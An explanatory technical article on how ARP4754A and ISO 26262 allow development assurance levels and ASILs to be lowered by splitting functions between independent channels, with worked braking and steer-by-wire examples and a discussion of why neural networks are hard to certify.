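# Lowering assurance levels through independent channels: ARP4754A, ISO 26262 and neural networks

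## What is an assurance level, and why would an engineer want to lower one?

An assurance level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function or component, based on the harm its failure could cause. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, the most rigorous, to E. The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run the other way, from D, the most rigorous, to A. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754A, 2010) contains the aviation rules, and the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles* series (ISO 26262, 2018) contains the automotive ones.

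Both standards also let engineers lower a grade. Engineers may split a critical function between independent channels, which are separate paths from input to output that can each perform or check the function, and then develop a channel with less rigour than the whole function requires. This saving is attractive for any expensive component, but it matters more for components that nobody yet knows how to develop to the top grade, most pressingly neural networks. If placing ordinary programmed logic beside a neural network could justify lowering the network's grade, the same reasoning might apply well beyond aircraft and cars, even to systems that warn of nuclear attack.

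### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out, overheats and cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but a manufacturer can measure how often chips fail by tracking enough of them for long enough. Engineers call these random hardware failures and state their rate in FIT ("failures in time"). Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines one FIT as one failure in a billion hours.

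A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the implementation. Suppose a programmer forgot that an altitude can be negative. Every copy of the program, in every aircraft, then gives a wrong answer when the altitude is negative and a right answer the rest of the time. The program doesn't wear out. It fails as often as the triggering condition occurs, and a developer who knew about that condition would have fixed the program. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes a warning from DO-178C, aviation's guidance for airborne software, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

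Testing can show that a system is free of errors only if the system is simple. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts this in its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The amount of work required depends on how bad a malfunction could be.

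An assurance level grades the work that went into a system. A level A program has extensive evidence that people looked hard for mistakes, but no measured failure rate. Lohn matches the levels to hourly failure rates as a rough guide for AI designers, while admitting that this does the standards a disservice.

### From harm to grade

In aviation, the grade starts from the worst thing that could happen if the function failed. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways each function could be lost or malfunction, and sort the consequences into five classes. The table gives the FAA's classes, their probability limits and the corresponding levels.

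| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant extra workload for the crew, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
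| Minor | Slight extra workload, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The probability column is useful for parts whose failure rates somebody has measured. The level column deals with mistakes.

If an autopilot that can land the aircraft disconnects in cruise with a clear warning, the pilots take over and mostly just have extra work. If it commands the nose down a few metres above the runway and nobody notices in time, the aircraft crashes. The second failure is catastrophic, and the most severe failure determines the assurance level, so the function gets level A. Engineers call the function's level its FDAL. The computers and programs that carry out the function get their own levels, called IDALs, which also start at A unless the architecture justifies something lower.

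The class of a piece of equipment does not depend on whether regulations require it. The FAA points out that a required public address system may be capable of only minor failures, while an autoflight system, which is not required, may be capable of catastrophic ones.

ISO 26262 breaks the judgement into three factors. Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would hurt someone, not how often the failure occurs.

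Lohn reproduces the full table of 36 combinations, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gets no ASIL, only the label QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes suffice.

An emergency braking system could brake hard by mistake on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and traffic is close behind. People could die (S3), cars spend a good deal of time on motorways (E4), and neither driver can do much about it (C3). The sum is 10, so the requirement to prevent unwanted hard braking carries ASIL D. If the designers cap the braking force so that most drivers could cope, controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to ASIL C. Aviation engineers can also take account of a crew's ability to notice a failure and respond, but they include it in the severity class, whereas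 ISO 26262 rates controllability separately. Lohn notes that as automation makes human drivers less available to intervene, some systems will move up to higher ASILs.

### What a level costs

The clearest published measure of the burden is the number of objectives in DO-178C that developers must show they have met. Under the European regulator EASA's guidance on DO-178C, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts the objectives as follows.

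| Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the figures usually quoted; published counts of the last column vary by a few. "With independence" means, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* puts it, that someone who did not produce the item must verify it. (This is independence between people. The independence between channels that earns a lower level is a separate matter.)

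Going from level A to level C removes only nine objectives, but they are among the laborious ones, and the last column shows that developers may also check much more of their own work. At level C, testers must show that their tests execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also achieve what DO-178C calls modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and either the pump is running or an override is set. A single test in which the valve opens executes the statement, but level A requires at least four tests for the same line, and at least eleven for a decision with ten conditions. Level A developers must also examine any machine code the compiler added that does not trace back to the source. These two objectives account for the whole difference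 between the 71 objectives at level A and the 69 at level B.

The largest drop in the number of objectives is between levels C and D, where 36 no longer apply. An engineer who can justify lowering a component from C to D eliminates more objectives than one who justifies lowering it from A to C.

### Credit for architecture

The argument for lowering an assurance level starts with hardware. If a unit fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails in a given hour is 10⁻⁵. If two such units run side by side, either can do the job alone, and their failures are independent, then the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That is a tenth of the catastrophic limit, even though each unit's own failure rate is ten thousand times the limit.

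Mistakes have no rates to multiply, but a version of the argument still applies. Suppose two teams build two different channels, and harm follows only if both go wrong together. Each channel may still contain errors, but an accident requires an undetected error in each, both triggered at the same moment. That seems much less likely than a single error in a single channel, so perhaps each team could do less of the work, a reduction called architectural credit. Nobody can calculate how much less likely the coincidence is, so the standards fix the size of the credit by rule. ARP4754A lists permitted assignments, and ISO 26262 lists permitted splits, which it calls ASIL decomposition.

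ISO defines decomposition as sharing out redundant safety requirements among sufficiently independent elements that serve the same safety goal, to reduce the ASIL of those requirements. A note adds that it does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failure. Decomposition therefore reduces the work required to guard against mistakes, but the hardware must still meet its numerical targets. In aviation, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the FAA circular that recognises ARP4754A, tells manufacturers to put their proposed levels and the justification for them in a certification plan, which needs the FAA's agreement.

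Using several channels justifies a lower assurance level only if the channels are independent. Two copies of the same program give no protection against a mistake in that program, since both will produce the same wrong answer from the same input. Two different programs can still share a faulty requirement, a sensor or a power supply. When one cause directly makes two or more channels fail, engineers call this a common-cause failure. A cascading failure, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, can also disable several channels.

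ISO gives an example of a shared cause that a check can miss. A system compares two temperature sensors and shuts down safely if they differ by 5 °C or more. If something makes both drift in the same direction, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps running on two wrong readings. The FAA describes an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitor because the short lies in the path of the signal being monitored. The FAA's list of possible common causes ranges from fire and fluid leaks to errors in requirements, maintenance and manufacturing.

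Under the FAA's definitions, the manufacturer must show that failures are independent. Any set of failures not shown to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. A second channel therefore gets no credit if its independence from the first is in doubt.

### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that no person chose. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights by showing the network many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error. DO-178C assumes instead that people refine system requirements into software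 requirements, and those into code, and can trace each step in both directions. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C, including its central claim that the high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements. For a network that finds runways in camera images, nobody can write down that refinement or trace an individual weight to a requirement. Coverage testing also reveals little, because the code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and one image may execute nearly all of it. Lohn contrasts trained systems with conventional braking software, whose designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors. Reviewers can check those decisions, but the designer of a trained system has made no such explicit decisions for them to review.

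Accuracy is a separate problem from traceability. Lohn calculated in 2020 that a classifier handling ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to stay within one error per thousand hours, the most lenient rate on his aviation scale. The best image classifiers of the time were wrong more than 1% of the time. The comparison is harsh because one misread frame would not necessarily bring down an aircraft, and classifiers have improved since then. But better accuracy would not improve traceability.

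### The editions in force

ISO first published ISO 26262 in 2011 as *Road vehicles*, and the second edition replaced it in December 2018. Part 9, which covers decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures, remains current, though ISO lists it as "to be revised". A third edition is under way. According to the ISO project listing, a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, is due to open on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put publication no earlier than 2027 and named artificial intelligence among the topics for updating.

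In aviation, SAE International published ARP4754A in December 2010 and followed it on 20 December 2023 with ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), and a revised companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a September 2026 guide from the software vendor Jama Software, most active civil programmes still work under ARP4754A, and the FAA has never revised the circular that recognises it. The guide also reports that ARP4754B keeps the general principles for assigning levels, while the detailed method, including how to substantiate a reduction for independence, has moved to ARP4761A.

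## How does ARP4754A share a level between independent channels?

ARP4754A lets engineers lower a level based on which errors would have to coincide to cause an accident. They start from one failure condition and identify every combination of malfunctions that could produce it. In each combination, either one part must be developed to the full level, or two independent parts must be developed to one level below it. The other parts may go lower still.

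SAE's committee wrote these rules with its counterpart at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, to correct problems with the 1996 edition. Beland (2008) listed those problems in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, which presented the draft at an FAA conference. Engineers had not always based the initial level on a rigorous safety analysis, they found it hard to tell "independence" from "dissimilarity", and they often tied levels to probabilities improperly. The draft used other abbreviations for FDAL and IDAL, but its combinations match the published ones. The avionics maker Garmin and the aircraft maker Textron cited the published combinations in comments printed in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017).

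### From a failure condition to a functional failure set

Engineers first take a failure condition from the functional hazard assessment. Its severity sets the level of the top-level function.

Next they draw a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate means any one of the causes beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. Suppose a warning light goes dark if its bulb fails or if both its power supplies fail. The smallest combinations of failures that put it out are {bulb} and {supply 1, supply 2}.

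ARP4754A calls such a combination a functional failure set. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, by Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, treats it as equivalent to a minimal cut set in fault-tree analysis, which is a group of failures that is necessary and sufficient to cause the failure at the top of the tree. The set's members can be functions, sub-functions or items, and can belong to different systems. According to Beland, a member may misbehave because of a random failure or a systematic error.

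The bulb is the only member of its set, so it gets the full level. The standard permits this even for a catastrophic condition, though certification authorities may ask the manufacturer to show that level A work is rigorous enough when nothing else would prevent an accident. The power supplies could share the level, but only if the engineers show that they are independent. Engineers check independence first, then assign FDALs to the functions, then IDALs to the hardware and software items. They repeat the process for every failure condition, and each function or item keeps the highest level that any condition requires.

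### Option 1 and Option 2

For a set with several independent members, engineers can choose between two options.

| Failure condition | One member, or members not independent | Option 1 | Option 2 | Lowest level for any other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | one member at A | two members at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | one member at B | two members at C | D |
| Major | C | one member at C | two members at D | no fixed minimum |
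| Minor | D | one member at D | each member at the level its own effects require | no fixed minimum |

In every row, each of the other members must also have at least the level that matches the worst effect an error in that member could have by itself. If a backup computer could cause a hazardous failure by itself, it needs level B even where the table would allow C.

A catastrophic condition therefore permits A with C, or B with B. In its comments to EASA, Thales gave A, C, C and B, B, C, C as accepted combinations for larger sets. The wording that Garmin quoted also requires the work of establishing the members' independence to stay at level A. The draft, worded slightly differently, kept the overall integration process at level A.

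Even where the items in two independent channels can be level B, manufacturers must still develop and integrate the functions of the aircraft and its systems at level A. Beland made this point in reply to CAST, a group of software specialists from the certification authorities.

Sorokos and colleagues express the two options numerically by numbering the levels from A = 4 down to E = 0. If the failure condition requires level *k*, Option 1 needs one member at *k* or higher, and Option 2 needs two members at *k* − 1 or higher. Under both options, every other member needs at least *k* − 2, so no member can drop more than two levels. They describe this limit as stricter than the rules in other standards. Their formula leaves out the condition about each member's own effects.

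The cheaper option depends on what each level costs. Sorokos and colleagues use illustrative costs of 50 for level A, 40 for B and 20 for C, so A with C costs 70 and B with B costs 80. The choice is more complicated when parts belong to several sets at once, as real parts usually do. In their example, four parts form four overlapping sets: part 1 by itself, parts 1 and 2, parts 2 and 3, and parts 2, 3 and 4. Each set can be taken to threaten a different level A function. Part 1 has to be A because it is alone in its set. Part 2 can then be C, because part 1 is already at A. With part 2 at C, part 3 has to be A, and part 4 can be C. The total is 140. Setting parts 2 and 3 both to B would also satisfy the rules but cost 150.

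*DALculus*, by Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, formalised the rules for assigning levels and introduced a tool to check or optimise an assignment. An aircraft system can have hundreds of thousands of possible assignments, so Sorokos and colleagues later wrote software to search for cheap ones.

Availability matters as well as cost, so a member that is available much more often than the other should generally get the higher level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical use of Option 1 in which a simple monitor gets level A and the complicated function it checks gets level C. This arrangement appeals to people who want to use neural networks in aircraft, because the network could be the function at level C.

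### Two kinds of independence

ARP4754A distinguishes two kinds of independence, because mistakes can enter at two stages.

Functional independence means that two functions differ enough that a single error in a requirement, or in how people interpreted it, is unlikely to affect both. Item development independence means that two items are developed differently enough that a single development error is unlikely to affect both. Beland gives errors in hardware or software design, the programming language and the design tools as examples.

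A system can have one kind of independence without the other. Suppose two teams write a ground-proximity warning from the same specification, using different languages and tools. Their programs have item development independence, but if the specification sets the minimum height too low, both will warn too late. Now suppose an aircraft measures its height once from air pressure and once by bouncing radio waves off the ground, with both calculations running on the same model of computer and the same operating system. The functions are independent, but one bug in the operating system could stop both.

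According to Beland, physical separation does not justify a lower assurance level. Placing two computers at opposite ends of the aircraft protects them against a fire, but not against a bug they share.

The two kinds of independence give four combinations.

| Functional independence | Item development independence | FDALs | IDALs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Option 1 or 2 | Option 1 or 2, from the same row of the table |
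| Yes | No | Option 1 or 2 | Full level for the common items |
| No | Yes | Full level | Option 1 or 2, from the same row of the table |
| No | No | Full level | Full level |

"Full level" here means the level that the top-level failure condition demands.

The second row follows from the fault tree. The operating system in the height example sits beneath both functions, so its failure alone would lose both measurements. That makes it a functional failure set with one member, which gets no reduction. The engineers may still develop both sets of functional requirements at level B, but if losing both measurements would be catastrophic, the operating system needs level A. They must also check that the computer keeps the functions apart. If a fault in one calculation can corrupt the other through shared memory, the functions are not independent, and the engineers may have to revise the FDALs too.

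The third row covers N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to one specification and the system compares the results. The items may receive lower levels, but the specification keeps the full level because all the programs depend on it. Beland told the certification authorities that the committee did not intend the guidance to endorse the technique.

### Stopping an aircraft in two ways

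SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* follows a wheel brake system through three tiers: the aircraft, the brake system and the brake control unit. A smaller example is enough to show how ARP4754A shares an assurance level between independent channels.

An airliner can slow down after landing with its wheel brakes or with its thrust reversers, which redirect air from the engines forwards. Suppose that either one could stop the aircraft on every runway it uses (real reversers are seldom that powerful), and that losing both would be catastrophic. The function "slow the aircraft on the ground" then gets level A.

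The top of the fault tree is an AND gate, because the aircraft fails to slow down only if the brakes and the reversers are both lost. The reversers have a controller that commands them to open and a separate lock that holds them shut in flight. The reversers are lost if the controller fails to command them open or the lock fails to release. The functional failure sets are therefore {brakes, reverser controller} and {brakes, reverser lock}.

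The engineers then look for functional independence. The brakes press on discs in the wheels when the pilot pushes the pedals, and the reversers redirect air when the pilot pulls a lever, so most of their requirements have nothing in common. But both need to detect that the aircraft has landed. If one requirement defines "on the ground" for both and the definition is wrong, the pilots could touch down with neither working. The engineers could develop that shared requirement at level A. Suppose they instead have the brakes detect a landing from wheel speed and the reversers from the weight on the landing gear.

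Once the developers have established functional independence, they can assign the FDALs. Under Option 1 they could put the brakes at A and the reversers at C, and under Option 2 they would put both at B. If airlines are allowed to fly with a reverser out of service, the brakes are available more often than the reversers, which favours Option 1 with the brakes at A.

If the brake computer and the reverser controller also have item development independence, the natural choice is to give the brake computer an IDAL of A and the reverser controller an IDAL of C. Swapping these would still give the pair an A and a C, but the brakes would then have level A requirements and level C software, while the reversers had level C requirements and level A software. Two mistakes missed by level C work, one in the brake software and one in the reverser requirements, could then together leave the aircraft unable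 to slow down. Beland tells engineers to check these cross-combinations whenever an item's level differs from that of its function.

The engineers must also consider a second failure condition, a reverser opening in flight. Assume that this is catastrophic too. It requires a false command from the controller and a false release from the lock, so the set is {reverser controller, reverser lock}. If these two are also independent, Option 1 allows A for the lock and C for the controller.

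| Item | Aircraft cannot slow down | Reverser opens in flight | Final IDAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake computer | A | not involved | A |
| Reverser controller | C | C | C |
| Reverser lock | C | A | A |

Only the reverser controller ends up below A. Its software developers must meet 62 DO-178C objectives instead of 71, and they may check much more of their own work. Bringing the lock up to A may take little work. If an item is simple enough to test or analyse completely against its requirements and the identified failure conditions, EASA agrees that doing so can count as equivalent to level A, and gives electro-mechanical devices as an example.

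### Why the credit is available only once

Suppose the engineers had chosen Option 2, with the brakes and the reversers both at level B, and then wanted to split the braking between two independent computers. The row for hazardous conditions allows a level B function to use two members at level C. Applying that row would leave the aircraft with two brake computers at C and the reversers at B.

ARP4754A rules this out. The condition at the top of the tree is still catastrophic, so the engineers have to stay in the catastrophic row however many times they divide the function. That row requires the complete set to contain one member at A or two at B. C, C, B has only one B, so at least one brake computer has to be raised to B. If the engineers had started from Option 1, with the brakes at A and the reversers at C, they could have used two brake computers at B, because B, B, C satisfies the row.

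Without this rule, engineers could keep splitting until no part of the system had received thorough development. The certification authorities worried that manufacturers would apply the table repeatedly and support a level A function with four members at C. On a slide jokingly headed "DALgebra", Beland substitutes one permitted pair into another to arrive at "B\*D\*C\*C = A?". Engineers prevent this by tracing every item's level back to the original failure condition.

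The draft contained one other way to lower the level, which did not require independence. It applied to systems that matter only when an unusual event occurs, such as a fire or a sudden change in wind. Beland shows a graph relating the level to the probability of the event. Operations that the crew plans, such as automatic landings, do not qualify.

### Common mode analysis

Engineers have to support any claim of independence with evidence, and much of it comes from common mode analysis. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* places this method within common cause analysis, along with zonal safety analysis, which looks for dangers to equipment in the same compartment, and particular risk analysis, which covers hazards such as lightning or fragments from a burst engine.

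In a common mode analysis, engineers compare how the members of a functional failure set were specified, built, installed and maintained. The following questions apply this method to the brakes and reversers.

| What engineers compare | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Do both depend on one definition of "on the ground"? |
| Tools | Did the same compiler produce both programs? |
| Teams | Did the same people interpret the requirements for both? |
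| Parts | Do both computers use the same processor, or parts from one faulty batch? |
| Environment | Could heat, vibration or a power surge upset both? |
| Installation and maintenance | Could a mechanic make the same mistake on both? |

When engineers find a common cause, they add it to the fault tree. In the software that Sorokos and colleagues built, a shared power supply becomes an event that can take out several components at once. This creates a smaller functional failure set, often with a single member, which requires a higher level. The engineers can then remove the shared element, contain its effects or develop it to the full level. If they cannot demonstrate independence, the IDALs return to the level of the function. They also have to repeat the independence check after assigning IDALs, because choosing the same processor for two items can undermine a claim that was sound before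 the functions were implemented.

For catastrophic conditions, authorities have disagreed about whether developing the shared element to level A is enough, and the hardest cases had been electronic flight controls. Under their rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and an error in a shared element can have the same effect as a single failure. Specialists from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian regulators met from February 2022 to April 2025 to settle a common position, which appears in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. They discussed, among other things, whether good development can make errors unlikely enough, or whether the design must also tolerate any remaining errors through monitoring or dissimilar parts.

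The group traces what can happen once an input, operating condition or crew action triggers an error. The resulting fault may have no further effect, or it may lead to a failure that a monitor or a vote between channels can still catch. In the group's method, engineers assess how well the system tolerates such errors and what further protection is feasible. If some exposure remains, they decide whether to accept it by considering factors such as service history, simplicity, extra testing and the crew's ability to intervene.

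These assessments are qualitative, which the Certification Management Team gives as one reason authorities struggled to apply a consistent standard. A manufacturer can therefore follow the table exactly and still have to negotiate over whether two channels are independent enough to use it.

### Where the rules are now

The 2023 revisions moved the detailed method into its own appendix in ARP4761A, the document that also covers common cause analysis. ARP4761A splits the functional hazard assessment into separate aircraft-level and system-level assessments. It also adds cascading effects analysis as a named method, which gives engineers a formal way to trace how one failure affects other systems.

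Authorities have only partly recognised the new edition. Jama Software reports that, according to an EASA memorandum of December 2024, the agency currently accepts the European version of ARP4754B as the standard, although such memoranda are informative and are not a formal means of compliance. The FAA states in its 2026 lists of certification issues that its 2011 circular covers the required aspects of ARP4754B. A manufacturer that wants to use the new edition for a large aeroplane still needs to discuss it with the authority early.

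### The dispute over safety objectives

In 2016 EASA proposed adding assurance levels to its guidance on system safety. The existing guidance had a figure matching each severity class to a tolerated probability, and EASA wanted to add a row to the figure with the matching assurance level. It also wanted to state, under safety objectives, that a development error that could cause a catastrophic condition calls for level A.

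Manufacturers objected that this would turn a method into a target. Airbus wrote that assigning a level "is not a Safety Objective" and called the idea brand new. Thales feared that officials would read the figure literally and stop accepting combinations such as B, B, C, C. Garmin pointed out that the passage included the part of ARP4754A's principle about single errors but omitted the rule for combinations of errors. Textron complained that the regulation itself did not mention development errors, so EASA would have to amend it first.

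Others supported EASA. GE Aviation considered the link between severity and level accepted practice. A commenter signing as "UoY" said that many organisations saw only the probability target and discovered later that they also had to do assurance work. According to the commenter, they then tried to convert that work into a probability, which was "theoretically and practically incorrect". An explicit second target would have corrected this mistake. Boeing, however, warned that printing levels beside probabilities in the same figure could suggest a connection between the two.

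EASA defended its reasoning by arguing that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a required level of confidence in the development process, such as level A, that the manufacturer must meet. That is compatible with architectural credit if the requirement applies to the top-level function. The manufacturers' worry was justified on this point, however, because the proposed passage applied the requirement to individual functions and items, where the credit operates.

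After 58 comments from 16 stakeholders, EASA withdrew the passage because it considered it too controversial for a routine update. It instead accepted wording from Airbus and Thales for the section on methods of compliance. Under that wording, the assurance level should match the severity of the failure conditions to which a function or item contributes, and manufacturers can take credit for the system's architecture, including functional or item development independence.

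## How does ISO 26262 split an ASIL, and where does it differ from aviation?

ISO 26262 lets engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assign them to different parts of the car, and develop one or both parts to a lower ASIL. It permits larger reductions than ARP4754A does, including one that leaves a part with only ordinary quality management.

The process begins with a safety goal, a top-level statement such as "the car must not lose its steering while driving". Engineers derive more detailed requirements from the goal, and each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of all the goals it serves. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls this ASIL inheritance a common thread of the standard. Decomposition is the exception, because it lowers the ASIL partway down the chain of requirements.

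### The permitted splits

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter before the bracket is the level to which engineers develop the requirement after the split. The letter inside is the ASIL of the safety goal. If engineers split C(D) again, they get B(D) and A(D), not B(C) and A(C), because the safety goal is still ASIL D.

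The bracket shows anyone who later works on the part that B(D) is not the same as B. A B(D) element guards against a hazard graded D, it relies on a second element elsewhere in the car, and some of the work on it must still meet ASIL D. An engineer who saw only the B might reuse the element without the second one.

### The two conditions

Each of the new requirements must satisfy the original requirement on its own, and the elements that implement them must be sufficiently independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives both conditions as prerequisites for meeting an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements. If the elements are not independent enough, both requirements inherit the original ASIL (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

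Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, argue that "requirements decomposition" would be a better name. They illustrate this with an incorrect split. An ASIL D requirement states that a failure of the steering actuators must not leave the car without directional control. The engineers assign front-wheel steering to ASIL C(D) and rear-wheel steering to ASIL A(D). But if the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels can hardly keep the car on the road, so the rear steering does not satisfy the original requirement. The front and rear steering also take their commands from one computer, so they are not independent. On a Japanese functional safety blog, sakurai (2020) concludes from this example that the engineers split the hardware when they should have split the requirement.

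A similar problem can arise with braking in electric cars. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, by Parker, Godof and colleagues, describes wheels that each have a friction brake and a motor that slows the car by generating electricity. The motor cannot meet the car's full braking needs at high speed or when the battery is full, so engineers could not split the requirement "provide the braking the driver asks for" between the motor and the friction brake. They might be able to split a weaker requirement, such as keeping some braking at each wheel, if the motor could always provide that much.

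### What stays at the original level

Decomposition applies only to systematic failures, so it does not change the targets for random hardware failures. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) lists the opposite belief as one of ten misconceptions.

The distinction is clearest for an element marked QM(D). *ASILデコンポジション (2)* (sakurai, 2018) describes a microcontroller that must not switch on a certain function while the car is moving. A simple hardware circuit cuts the signal whenever the car moves. The circuit gets D(D) and the microcontroller QM(D), so the manufacturer can reuse the microcontroller's software without redeveloping it under ISO 26262. In reply to a reader, sakurai wrote that the microcontroller has no safety requirements for systematic failures but keeps the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

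Engineers must also integrate and test the combined elements to the original ASIL. The confirmation measures, which are ISO's independent reviews, audits and final safety assessment, must follow the original ASIL as well. If this scrutiny dropped to the lower level too, nobody would check the claim of independence as rigorously as the hazard requires.

### Choosing where to split

Favaro and Piovesan give the example of a computer that reads several sensors and starts an electric motor. Starting the motor at the wrong moment would be dangerous, so the goal "avoid the undesired activation of the motor" gets ASIL D. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one of them could start the motor at the wrong moment. The sensors and the software therefore all inherit ASIL D.

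Before splitting anything, they look for parts that cannot cause the hazard. The motor turns only if it receives precisely timed signals in three phases, which a faulty driver circuit could not produce by accident. The driver circuit, its command line and the motor can therefore drop to QM. This reduction isn't decomposition and needs no second channel, but they could not have made it with a motor that runs on a continuous signal.

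The hazard analysis also shows that a false start is dangerous only above a certain speed. The design adds a speed sensor and a rule that the motor must not run above that speed. Adding the rule does not by itself lower any ASIL. If the rule runs on the same processor as the main program, both depend on the same operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit, and an error in any of these could make both fail.

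The developers put the rule on a separate chip, a programmable gate array with its own clock and power supply, which costs about a tenth as much as a full microcontroller. The chip gets ASIL D(D) and the main processor gets QM(D). Because the chip runs no software, its developers don't need to follow the software part of ISO 26262.

The other two splits look worse here. B(D) + B(D) would require two comparable processors and separately designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. With C(D) + A(D), the main processor might have to take the C, although the simple chip is the intuitive choice. In their project, that chip could be an older design that the customer insisted on reusing, or could be too simple for the more complex safety functions.

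### Independence and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 has two easily confused terms for separation between elements. The safety consultancy exida explains how the 2011 edition defines them. Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the elements can violate a safety goal. Independence means that no common-cause failure can do so either.

Suppose a car's radio software, rated QM, and its brake software, rated ASIL D, run on one processor. The radio software could make the brakes fail by overwriting the brake software's memory or taking too much processor time, so engineers protect the memory and limit the radio's processor time. Once they have ruled out every way the radio software could disrupt the brake software, they have freedom from interference and can leave the radio at QM. A power failure would still stop both programs, but the radio can stay at QM because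 nobody relies on it to stop the car.

Memory protection is enough to let a QM program share a processor with an ASIL D one. Decomposing an ASIL D requirement between two programs requires more, because each program has to work when the other fails, and a power failure could stop both.

Both definitions allow a cascading failure if it does not violate a safety goal, as exida points out. Part 9 uses "interference" more narrowly, for failures that spread from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. Two ASIL B elements cannot interfere with each other in this sense, but they can still lack freedom from interference.

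### Analysing a steering system

Engineers use dependent failure analysis to test claims of independence. A steer-by-wire car is a good example because no shaft connects its steering wheel to its road wheels. Sensors measure the driver's movements and electric actuators turn the wheels. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* (2026) rates loss of steering as ASIL D. Possible causes of this loss include faults in the sensors, communication, control, actuators, power supply and mechanical parts. After a fault, the system must keep steering until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver.

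Suppose a manufacturer builds two steering channels, each with its own steering-wheel sensor, computer and set of motor windings. Either channel alone can keep the car in its lane until the car has slowed down. The manufacturer proposes splitting the ASIL D requirement into an ASIL B requirement for each channel, written B(D) + B(D).

Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in Achieving 'Freedom from Interference'* describes a typical worksheet. The engineers proceed as follows.

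1. They choose a pair of elements and record why they chose it, for instance because the elements are redundant or use the same external resource.
2. They look for a single root cause that could affect both.
3. They describe how each element would fail, and the effects on the element and on the car.
4. They list existing measures that prevent the cause or control its effects.
5. They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, change the design.

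To analyze cascading failures, engineers trace the data passing from a source element to a destination element. They record each element's ASIL and the operating modes in which the failure matters. They check for timing faults (one program blocks another or never finishes), memory faults (one program overwrites another's data) and communication faults (messages arrive late, corrupted, repeated or not at all).

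Applied to the two steering channels, the analysis might produce these entries.

| Cause | Effect | Type | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery feeds both computers, and its voltage drops | Both computers restart and the car loses steering | Common cause | Give each channel its own supply |
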